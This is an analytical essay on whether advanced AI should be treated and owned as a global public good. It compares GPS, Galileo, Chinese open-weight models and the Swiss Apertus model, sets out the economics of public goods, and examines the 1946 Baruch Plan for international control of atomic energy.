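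Galileo's joint ownership prevented any one member state from cutting off another, but it gave little protection to a country that left. The EU owns Galileo on behalf of its member states. Besides the open signal, the system has an encrypted service for governments. Britain had put about £1.2 billion into the programme by its government's estimate. After Brexit, it lost access to the encrypted service, and its companies lost the right to do the most sensitive work. Britons still use the open signal like everyone else.

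### China's models and the language of public goods

China's government describes AI in terms much closer to premise 4 than any Washington has used. In its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it wrote that AI can be an "international public good" that benefits humanity. The plan calls for more open-source development and for helping poorer countries build data centres and train staff. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn.

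The plan mostly uses "public good" more loosely than economists do, to mean that many countries should benefit. It also calls for respect for national sovereignty. An organisation of this kind could give other countries a say in common standards, but the plan does not offer them a share in any Chinese model or a vote on what Chinese companies build. Of the five senses of "public", China is offering access and some of the benefit, while keeping ownership and control.

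The offer is credible because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies have published the weights of strong models. People abroad can download these weights and run the models in their own countries without sending anything to China. If they use DeepSeek's own app instead, their questions go to servers in China, where the authorities can demand them. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data because it found the company's answers about privacy inadequate.

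They can also change the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity trained DeepSeek's R1 model further to undo its censorship and published the result, without needing permission from DeepSeek or Beijing. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this with Fable 5, so in this respect a private Chinese model was under less national control than a private American one.

The Chinese government could still restrict what its companies publish next. In 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added several AI technologies, including the kind that recommends videos, to its list of exports that require a licence. Any limits it placed on foreign access to AI models in 2026 did not include a ban on publishing weights. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, were still public in December. Alibaba, however, has not released the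 weights of its model on TecAdmin's November list. A company may withhold weights for profit or because officials have asked it to, and outsiders often can't tell which.

### Apertus

Apertus is more open than any of these. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code, versions of the model saved during training and enough detail about the training data for others to reconstruct that data. Another laboratory with as much compute could therefore repeat the training and check what went into it, which is impossible with most open-weight models. The licence, unlike Meta's for Llama, is irrevocable as long as users keep to its terms.

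Swiss taxpayers paid for most of it. The programme behind Apertus received 20 million francs from the federal institutes of technology and more than 10 million hours of chip time on a public supercomputer in Lugano. That is a small budget beside those of the leading companies, and the model is correspondingly modest. The larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so

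6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations.

This is less than the 10<sup>25</sup> in the Sanders bill, which the most capable models had already reached in 2023. When Apertus came out, its developers compared it with open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 from 2024, and it was weaker in mathematics and programming than the leading models of the time. By the end of 2026 it was far behind the frontier. Its strength is its range of languages. About 40% of the training data was not in English, and the data covered more than a thousand languages, including Romansh, which a few tens of thousands of Swiss people speak.

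Nobody seems to have tried to withdraw Apertus, but this is weak evidence about whether a state can be trusted with a frontier model, because the Swiss government gives up hardly any military or commercial advantage by letting foreigners download a model of this quality. If Swiss universities had trained a model as good at breaking into computers as Mythos 5, the government might well have kept it secret, and many people would have thought that right.

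### What published weights protect

The four cases differ most in what users would still have after a withdrawal.

| System | Who could withdraw it | Whether anyone has | What users would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government or Anthropic | Yes, in June 2026 | Older or rival models |
| GPS | The US government | It degraded the civilian signal until May 2000 | Receivers that also work with Galileo and other systems |
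| Chinese open-weight models | Beijing or the companies, for hosted services and new versions | Alibaba ended one free service in 2026 | Copies they have downloaded |
| Apertus | The Swiss institutions, for new versions | No known case | Copies they have downloaded, and the means to repeat the training |

To recall a published model, its maker would have to find and delete every copy. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares this with the US government's attempt in the 1990s to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Programs such as PGP were soon freely available around the world, and the controls hurt American companies without doing much for security. The comparison fits open-weight models well, but not Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic never released.

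Someone may ask the makers of Apertus to delete personal data that the model has memorised, but they can't alter the copies that other people hold. In their terms, they advise users to download a new filter every six months to remove such data from the model's answers, but they have no easy way of knowing who does so.

If researchers discovered after publication that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, neither a government nor an international owner could do what Washington did in June. People who want AI to be public disagree about publication. Some mainly fear that a state will take a useful system away, and for them publication is the best protection available. Others want the public to be able to stop a harmful system, which no public, however large, can do after the system is published.

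Users also need a computer that can run the file. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A typical data-centre chip of that period has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital would need at least 13 of them to run the model. The larger Apertus, at two bytes per weight, needs 140 gigabytes, or two chips. A hospital could afford two chips, but for the stronger model it would probably rent space in a data centre, quite possibly from an American cloud company. The US government could then try to interrupt a Kenyan hospital's use of a Chinese model, though it would again be relying on doubtful legal powers.

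Publishing a model's weights also gives users no right to the next version. A downloaded copy keeps working as well as it did at first, but its knowledge of the world goes out of date and its users fall behind competitors with newer models. They can train it further if they have the money and the chips. New users also depend on download sites, the largest of which, Hugging Face, is an American company that China has blocked since 2023. If a court or government made it remove a model, existing copies would survive, but new users would have to find someone willing to share one. A country that wanted to be sure of access would have to download the weights before it needed them.

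An international owner could add most in these areas, by continuing to train new versions and by running them for countries without enough chips. It would need more than legal title to do that, because American export rules apply to goods and technology inside the United States whoever owns them. The joint owners of a model in a Virginia data centre could receive the same letter as Anthropic did, unless a treaty exempted them.

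## What a global public good is, and how far AI fits

Premise 4 is that the world should treat advanced AI as a global public good. Economists define a public good more narrowly than politicians usually do. Most commercial AI products don't fit the economists' definition, but some other parts of AI fit it well, such as published research on making models safe. Even a good that fits the definition perfectly doesn't have to be publicly owned.

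### Rivalry and exclusion

The modern theory of public goods began with a 1954 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson, which was two and a half pages long (Pickhardt, 2006, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). Samuelson wrote about "collective consumption goods", which one person can consume without leaving less for anyone else. Economists now call this property *non-rivalry*. Bread is rival because two people can't eat the same slice, while a weather forecast is non-rival because a million people can use it as easily as one.

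Later economists, above all Richard Musgrave, added *non-excludability*, which means that once the good exists, keeping people from using it is impossible or far too expensive. A good can have either property, both or neither, which gives four types of good.

| | Easy to exclude people | Hard to exclude people |
|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Private good: food, a phone | Common-pool resource: ocean fish, groundwater |
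| One person's use leaves as much for others | Club good: a streaming service, an academic journal | Public good: street lighting, a stable climate |

Both properties are matters of degree. A toll road is non-rival at night but rival at rush hour. In his 1968 chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the economist James Buchanan called the strict definition "highly restrictive". Under that definition, a pure public good is equally available to everyone in "the relevant community", which may be as small as one street.

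Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern extended the idea to the whole world in a 1999 book for the UN Development Programme. They defined a global public good as one whose benefits reach several groups of countries, and preferably all kinds of people, without harming the prospects of future generations. The eradication of smallpox is a clear example, because nobody catches the disease now and children not yet born will be protected too.

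The word *commons* causes confusion because some people use it for anything that is free to all. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, uses it as Elinor Ostrom did after studying fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In her sense, a commons has a community with definite members who make the rules for using it. A fishing ground that is open to all and has no rules is not a commons in this sense, and the fishermen may well empty it. Garrido-Merchán therefore classifies a resource as a commons based on who makes the decisions about it, regardless of whether it is rival or excludable. One of Ostrom's principles is that most people affected by the rules can help change them. This resembles premise 2, although Ostrom found it in communities that excluded outsiders.

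International law has a further category, the *common heritage of mankind*. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies it to minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. No state may claim this seabed. The rights to its minerals belong to mankind, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Yet a lump of manganese from the seabed is a private good in the economists' sense, since only one company can smelt it and can easily keep it from others. Humanity can therefore jointly own goods that are not public goods.

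The convention also shows how limited such ownership can be. The United States never joined it, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the same seabed. AI differs from the seabed in that the leading models already have owners, whereas no company had a working mine there when states negotiated the convention.

### How much to provide, and who would pay

People buy a private good until one more unit is worth no more to them than its price. With a public good, everyone uses the same units, so Samuelson added their benefits together. In his condition, a society should keep providing more of the good until

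MB<sub>1</sub> + MB<sub>2</sub> + … + MB<sub>n</sub> = MC,

where MB<sub>1</sub> is the value of one more unit to the first user, MB<sub>n</sub> is its value to the last, and MC is the cost of producing it.

Suppose ten countries are considering building an AI system for diagnosing disease. The basic version costs 20 and would be worth 3 to each country. The total benefit is 30, so they should build it. An upgrade costs another 20 and would be worth 2 to each, which just covers the cost. A second upgrade at the same price would be worth only 1 to each, or 10 in all, so they should stop after the first.

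But no country would build even the basic version by itself, because it would pay 20 for a benefit of 3. If all ten shared the cost, each would pay 2 and come out 1 ahead. Yet a country that paid nothing would come out 3 ahead, provided the others went on without it. Seven countries could cover the cost and still gain slightly, since their combined benefit is 21, but each would prefer to be one of the three that don't pay. Economists call this *free-riding*, and it can prevent a project that would benefit everyone.

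If the system runs on servers that the paying countries control, they can solve the problem by refusing access to any country that hasn't paid, which makes the system a club good. But a country that can afford only 1 then loses a benefit worth 3, even though letting it in would cost the others very little.

Now suppose one country would gain 25, while the other nine would still gain 3 each. It builds the system alone and gains 5 after paying for it. Admitting the others would raise the total benefit from 25 to 52, but the builder alone decides whether to do so, because it didn't need their money. It could let them in free, charge each of them 2, demand their votes at the United Nations, or admit only its allies.

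Frontier AI is much more like this second case. American and Chinese companies expect to earn enough from their models to build them without help from Kenya or Peru. The usual argument for collective funding, that nobody will build the thing otherwise, is therefore weak for frontier models. It is stronger for things the companies neglect, such as tools for languages with few paying customers.

Samuelson's condition also deals only with efficiency. It measures benefits by what users would pay, so a tool that saved lives in Malawi could count for less than one that saved American lawyers an hour a week. Anyone who wants AI to be a global public good for the sake of the poor needs an argument about fairness as well.

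### Best efforts, weakest links and total efforts

Global public goods also differ in how much cooperation they need. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguished several types, three of which are useful here. Deflecting an asteroid takes a *single best effort*. If one country succeeds, everyone is safe. Eradicating smallpox depended on the *weakest link*, because the disease could spread again from any country that still had it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Slowing climate change depends on *aggregate effort*, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

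Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, divide AI safety in the same way. A method for proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended would be a single best effort, because once one laboratory found it, every developer could use it. Monitoring is a weakest-link problem, since a careless developer in one country could endanger every other country. They treat common standards for safety tests as an aggregate effort and compare them with the phase-out of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They also warn that developers may move to countries with looser rules. If that happened often, standards would be closer to a weakest-link problem.

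An international laboratory could provide a good that depends on the single best effort, but so could a national laboratory or a company, as long as it shared the result. A weakest-link problem requires action by every country where a dangerous developer could work, including countries that would prefer not to take part.

### Five parts of AI

"AI" covers several things that differ in both rivalry and excludability.

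| Part of AI | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can someone exclude users? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No | Hardly, once many people have copies | Close to a public good |
| Access to a model on the maker's servers | A little, and more at busy times | Yes | Club good |
| Compute | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Safety knowledge | No | Only while it stays secret | Public good once published |
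| Avoidance of a worldwide catastrophe | No | No | Global public good |

Copying published model weights takes nothing from anyone who already has them. Garrido-Merchán points out that the work of maintaining a shared resource can still be scarce, since somebody has to host the files, document them and defend the licence. Users also need enough chips to run the model.

A company that hosts a model can serve millions of customers with it and can refuse any of them, as the order on Fable 5 showed. Each answer uses some chip time, so hosted access is slightly rival even when the servers aren't full.

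*Compute.* A chip working on one person's request can't work on another's at the same moment. Garrido-Merchán, following earlier research, adds that officials can easily detect, count and withhold chips, and that very few companies make them. These traits make compute easier for governments to control than data or weights, but also hard to share. *Governing AI for planetary health*, which argues for treating AI as a global commons, proposes regulating compute, data and energy. The operators of a free public supercomputer still have to ration its time, so making compute free does not make it a public good.

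If a laboratory publishes safety knowledge, such as a way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every other laboratory can use it. The laboratory can instead keep the method secret and sell safer products than its competitors.

*Avoidance of catastrophe.* If no AI system ever helps anyone start a pandemic, everyone benefits, including people who have never used a computer. Nobody could sell this protection to some people and withhold it from their neighbours. Of the five, it fits premise 4 best, but nobody can own the absence of an event. An international body could own only the laboratories, data centres or inspection equipment that help prevent a catastrophe.

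### Why AI systems rarely qualify as digital public goods

The Digital Public Goods Alliance already certifies *digital public goods*. Norway, Sierra Leone, the UN children's agency UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT started it in 2019, after a UN panel recommended more cooperation on open technology. Its nine requirements include an open licence, respect for privacy, relevance to the UN's development goals and a design that avoids harm. These go well beyond the economists' two properties, non-rivalry and non-excludability. A spying program that anyone can download has both properties, but the alliance would not certify it.

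At the beginning of 2026, its registry contained 241 certified goods, nearly all of them software, data or content. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University study for the Asian Development Bank, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why the registry contained almost no AI. They reviewed laws, policies and research, interviewed 21 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and then surveyed 37 specialists to see whether they shared the interviewees' views.

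Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, writes in a foreword that "not a single AI system" has received formal recognition. The main text dates that finding to 2025, while the claim in the summary is only that "very few" systems meet the standard. A few applications were under review in late 2025.

Much of the difficulty concerns training data. Advisers to the alliance recommended a pass-or-fail test based on the Open Source Initiative's definition of open AI. A developer would have to release the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build an equivalent system. The advisers would accept samples, synthetic data or controlled access where a developer couldn't release all the data. Stinckwich and colleagues still think the requirements may be too strict for many systems that serve the public, such as a medical model trained on patients' records.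 They recommend grading openness and letting bodies such as data trusts give approved users access to sensitive data.

This would let more useful systems qualify, but it would also make the label easier to abuse. Participants in an early workshop for the study warned of "open washing", in which a company calls its product a public good without really opening it. In the survey, experts who rated open source as more important tended to rate public benefit slightly lower, so they may not treat openness and public benefit as the same thing. This is weak evidence, since the survey covered only 37 people, whom the researchers recruited by email and through LinkedIn.

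Marwala also says the study refutes the idea that what benefits the public in one country will benefit the public in every country. The best evidence is about language and data. One official told the researchers that Cambodians would find AI useless if it didn't work in Khmer. Most of the data behind medical AI comes from a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, so the resulting tools may work less well on African or South Asian patients. Cost also mattered more to survey respondents from countries less prepared for AI, who gave "free of charge" an average importance of 4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.79 among the rest.

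This affects the ten-country calculation, which was based on every country benefiting from the system. If the system didn't work in Khmer, Cambodia would get almost no benefit from it, even if nobody denied it access. Somebody would first have to pay for Khmer data and local testers. An international owner might pay for these, but so might the Cambodian government or a foundation.

One interviewee, a policymaker from a developing country, worried that nobody has worked out who would maintain a truly global good for decades, whereas national projects at least have a state to support them. International ownership would not automatically solve this, since joint owners can also stop paying.

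### AI safety as a global public good

Some people call AI safety, rather than AI itself, a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues, who include researchers from Oxford, Beijing, Shanghai and Washington, use "AI safety" to mean measures against accidents, misuse and other harm. They distinguish the benefit of AI systems staying safe and under control from the means of achieving it. People everywhere share the benefit, but researchers, money and compute are limited, and a developer that hires a safety researcher makes her unavailable to other developers.

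They expect companies to spend too little on safety for the same reason none of the ten countries would build the system alone. A company that tests its model for another month pays the whole cost and loses sales to competitors, but most of the people it protects are not its customers. Countries have a similar problem if they fear a rival will spend its money on more powerful systems instead of safety.

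The phrase "global public good" has spread quickly, but people mean different things by it. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 called AI safety a global public good and wanted emergency plans and ways to verify that systems were safe. The Manhattan Declaration, issued that same month with 21 signatories, put more weight on shared scientific understanding of AI. A Chinese report released in Shanghai that July emphasised the ability to govern AI well. A government could endorse all three positions without committing to fund anything specific.

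Blomquist and colleagues see drawbacks in calling AI safety a global public good. A few companies and two or three governments largely determine how safe frontier AI is, and calling safety everybody's responsibility could give them an excuse to do less. Poorer countries may also suspect that worldwide safety rules would hold back their development, as many feared in the climate negotiations.

The most serious difficulty in treating AI safety as a global public good is that safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Research that shows what happens inside a model may help people supervise it, but may also help engineers make it more powerful. A government that treats AI as a military advantage would want to keep such research secret. Procedures for reporting accidents and tools for spotting harmful output are easier to share because they reveal less about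 how to build a better model. So the most useful safety knowledge may not become a public good, even if the whole world benefits from safety.

The paper sets out research questions and doesn't recommend any particular policy, and its many co-authors don't all agree with every point. It discusses shared standards, trusted intermediaries and help for countries with less expertise, but doesn't suggest international ownership of AI developers.

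### From the good to its owner

The definition of a global public good leaves open who should supply it. The World Health Organization coordinated the eradication of smallpox, but the Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine and national health services did most of the vaccinating, so no international body had to own the vaccine factories.

States, firms and charities have all supplied public goods by themselves. The US government provides GPS, and Swiss public institutions published Apertus. Volvo let competitors use its patent on the three-point seat belt for free. An American charity paid for much of the research behind the first successful polio vaccine, and another charity runs Wikipedia.

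Countries can fund something jointly without owning any of it. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. Drug companies sold the vaccines under an agreed maximum price and kept their factories and patents. Governments could likewise pay an AI company to make its model work in Khmer, on condition that it published the weights.

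Buchanan kept these questions apart as well. In *Which Goods Should Be Public*, another chapter of his book, he asked which goods a community should supply through government and which through the market. He thought the theory of public goods should help answer this, but the answer also depends on how well governments and markets work. Governments supply many private goods too, such as school meals. The Digital Public Goods Alliance requires every certified good to have a clearly documented owner, which may be a company.

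Some advocates argue directly for shared ownership. Internet Policy Review's *AI as commons* holds that AI tools and infrastructure "must belong to communities, not monopolies", because whoever controls data, computing and expertise has power comparable to that of the factory owners of the past. This may be a good reason to change who owns AI, but it is about power and would apply just as well if every AI product were a private good.

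Premise 4 can even conflict with the conclusion that an international body should own advanced AI. Suppose such a body owned a model as good at breaking into computers as Mythos 5. If it published the weights, it would supply something close to a public good but could no longer stop misuse. If it kept the model on its own servers and screened users, it would be running a club, even if every country could join. Supporters of international ownership would probably, and reasonably, prefer the club for a dangerous model. But they would then be defending joint control over who is excluded, rather than access for everyone.

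The case for international ownership is stronger if the public good is avoiding catastrophe, because that may require the power to stop a project. But owning one laboratory would give an international body no power over the others. To prevent a catastrophe through ownership, it would have to own every developer capable of causing one, and it would still need inspectors to look for any it had missed.

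## The Baruch Plan: international ownership of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States proposed that a United Nations body take ownership of the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and larger reactors, including the American ones. The United States would eventually have given up its atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union refused the plan. The plan is relevant to AI because its designers first considered inspection, decided it could not work, and explained in detail why they preferred ownership.

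### Why inspection looked hopeless

The design came from *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, led the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group of five that wrote it. Three of the others were executives at a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. The fifth, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

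An atomic bomb needs material whose atoms split in a chain reaction, and uranium is the only natural source of it. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the right kind, U-235. A country can separate U-235 from the rest, as the United States did at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, or it can run a reactor that turns some of the rest into plutonium, as it did at Hanford in Washington State. Power stations need the same materials, so a country with a civilian programme has already done most of the work for a bomb.

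In 1946, Barnard and colleagues unanimously rejected the obvious plan they had started with, which was to outlaw bombs, let each country run its own plants, and send inspectors. Inspectors would have to find out what an operator intended to do with material he was allowed to make. Inspection would also require an enormous staff, by one estimate 300 inspectors for a single plant of the Oak Ridge type. The inspectors would have to keep track of scientists, and probably students, as well as meters and accounts.

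An agency that only inspected would also do no research, so its inspectors would fall behind the people they were watching. They could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Good physicists would not want the job. Every search would amount to a public accusation of bad faith, and a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme itself.

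### How the Authority would have worked

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. Under their plan, an Atomic Development Authority within the United Nations would be the only body allowed to carry out the dangerous steps. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the treaty, whatever they say the uranium is for. The mine itself is the "red light", so nobody has to prove a motive. A government might hide one plant, but to build a bomb in secret it would have to hide every step from the mine onward.

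This argument for international ownership differs from those about fairness or shared wealth, and it depends more on who operates the mines than on who owns them.

 

A monopoly on operating the mines would expose cheating even if states kept legal title to them. The report itself accepted leases instead of ownership for uranium deposits.

The consultants divided atomic work by what it could contribute to a bomb:

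- *Dangerous work, for the Authority alone.* This covered mining and refining uranium, separating U-235, making plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. It also covered thorium, a metal from which a country that already had some uranium could make more bomb material.
- *Safer work, under licence.* Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, after some years, generate power.

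The Authority would lease fuel to the licensed reactors and approve their designs. Its engineers would notice anything odd when they visited to give advice. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to an international court and ask for access. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor that made the fuel, so roughly half of all atomic power would have been an international monopoly.

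The scheme for licensed reactors relied on *denaturing*, mixing the fuel with another form of the same element so that it would still produce power but would not readily explode. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a country with good engineers could undo this. The press gave the idea more weight than they had. Within two weeks of publication, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, gathered a group of its scientists to assess it, according to a State Department press notice, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call denaturing a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out.

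The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in, and a United Nations guard would have been only symbolic. Instead, the charter would have spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have had similar plants on theirs. A seizure would have warned the other countries without giving any country a lead. But if the system had collapsed, several countries would have been close to having a bomb that they could not have built alone.

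The report was much vaguer about who would govern. It called for an organisation "responsible to all peoples" but suggested that the Security Council might oversee it, and left the details to negotiators. Most of the uranium in the first bombs had come from the Belgian Congo, but neither Belgium nor the Congolese had a seat on the UN commission that was to discuss the plan. International ownership on these terms would have given a say to more governments, but to few of the people whose land held the uranium.

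### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and rewrote parts of the plan. He presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

Baruch's main addition was that the treaty would fix penalties for possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without its licence. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five permanent members agreed, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any penalty against itself. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He was worried about delay,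 because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The earlier report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's own history. Baruch also loosened the ownership requirement. He asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and for "dominion" over uranium in whatever form suited each deposit. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as leaving mining and refining to private industry. So even the official American plan accepted control instead of ownership in much of the system.

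The order of the steps caused as much trouble as the penalties. The United States would first share enough information for other countries to understand the proposal. After they ratified the treaty, it would share more and hand over its plants stage by stage. It would stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones only when the controls and penalties were working. Acheson's committee had already estimated that the first disclosures might let a well-equipped country build a bomb in four years instead of five.

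The Soviet Union, by contrast, would have had to open its territory early, because the Authority's first job was to survey the world's uranium. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium, and that the plan asked them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up very little.

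### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan on 19 June. Countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violation would be a crime against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own law. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance. Both would be under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

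Gromyko's plan did not provide for international ownership. It also reversed the order of steps in the American plan, since the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have to destroy them first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position over the next six months.

On 31 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto them, so the abstentions were enough to defeat the plan.

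The ten-to-nothing vote helps to explain the Soviet position. Most governments on the commission were friendly to Washington. If the Authority's board had looked similar, the Soviet Union could have expected to lose most votes about mines and reactors on its own soil, and joint ownership protects a member only if it can sometimes win such votes.

### Why it failed

The veto is probably the weakest explanation for the plan's failure, though it is the one contemporaries argued about most. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling Baruch's clause "unrealistic" as soon as he had finished speaking. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it was unnecessary, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without a Security Council vote, and no vote would make them fight if they didn't want to. Dropping the clause would have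 removed one Soviet objection, but not the objection to foreigners surveying Soviet uranium.

The American monopoly mattered more, because a government that thinks it is comfortably ahead has little reason to give up its lead. Many officials believed that the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage and made up for the smaller army they now had in Europe. They also expected the monopoly to last for years, and Groves doubted that the Soviet Union could get enough good uranium. The monopoly was weaker than they supposed. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed that the air force had access to 196 bombs, when the whole country had about seven.

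Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The documents in UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. This is strong evidence that the Baruch Plan would have failed in any form, but weaker evidence that an offer before Hiroshima, which nobody made, would have failed too.

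Espionage probably mattered less. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring early in 1946 damaged American trust, though historians disagree about how much it changed policy. Spying also made the American offer of information less valuable to Moscow, as did the Smyth Report, the official American account of the bomb project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies.

To reassure the Americans, foreign inspectors would have had to travel widely in the Soviet Union, and they would have learned where its factories and bases were. Any inspection system open enough to satisfy the Americans would therefore have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, a problem that goodwill might not have solved. International ownership did not remove it, because the Authority's geologists would have needed much the same access as inspectors.

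The American offer may also have been insincere. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope of agreement it had and was negotiating for propaganda, as was the Soviet Union. In July, a few weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The consultants seem to have been sincere, but the people who took over their plan were mostly willing to accept it only if the United States had to give up little.

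Waqar Zaidi's 2023 history, *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, gives a precedent for that suspicion. As *Silicon Sovereigns* summarises it, campaigners between the wars wanted to put aviation under international control, with an international air force to keep the peace. Many of the forces they proposed were really those of particular countries, often the proposer's own, under an international flag. A Soviet official could have made the same objection to an Authority that started with American plants, American science and a majority friendly to the United States.

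Zaidi and Dafoe think several of these causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail. If so, that limits what anyone can learn from the case.

 

Either government's reluctance would have prevented any agreement, and international ownership was never tried. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether an international owner could have run the mines and reactors well.

### Inspection after all

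The UN commission dissolved in 1952, three years after the first Soviet test. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, Atoms for Peace, for countries to share nuclear technology for civilian use. It led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, which Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) describes as a much weaker body that carried out "partial measures".

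Governments and companies run the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects, and the IAEA does not own them. These governments and companies declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check the records, take samples and install cameras. This is close to the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had considered hopeless.

It has done better than they expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and today nine do. American alliances and limits on exports deserve some of the credit. But inspection has also failed in ways the consultants would have recognised. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme until 1991 while inspectors visited its declared sites, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency never had power over the superpowers' weapons, which grew in number from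 fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

The IAEA does own a little uranium. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for member countries whose normal supply breaks down for political reasons. The reserve would not stop a government that wants a bomb, but it gives other governments less reason to build their own enrichment plants. The equivalent for AI would be a jointly owned data centre that a country could use if it lost access to a foreign model.

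### Uranium, chips, weights and know-how

The 1946 plan depended on uranium being scarce, bulky and impossible to copy. The ingredients of AI share these traits to very different degrees.

| | Can inspectors count it? | Can someone copy it? | Can a state hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Yes, with small errors | No | Small stocks easily; mines and large plants with difficulty |
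| Advanced chips | Yes at the factory; less well after resale | Only with an advanced chip factory | A few thousand easily; a very large data centre with difficulty |
| Weights | No | Yes, in minutes | Yes, on a few disks |
| Know-how | No | Yes, by teaching or hiring | Mostly |

Even plutonium is hard to count exactly. If a plant separates eight tonnes a year and measures it to within 1%, the possible error is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

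Among the inputs to AI, chips are the most similar to uranium. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips might draw 140 megawatts, as much power as over 100,000 American homes, and would be hard to hide from satellites and power companies. Hidden chips also lose their value within several years as better ones appear, whereas hidden plutonium stays usable for thousands of years.

But the red-light rule works badly for chips. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so a worldwide ban on private mining would have inconvenienced hardly anyone, whereas millions of advanced chips are already in lawful use. A treaty could reserve only the largest data centres or training runs for an international owner, but inspectors would then have to check what everyone else was running. They would have to judge the purpose of that computing, and the consultants had designed their plan to avoid such judgements.

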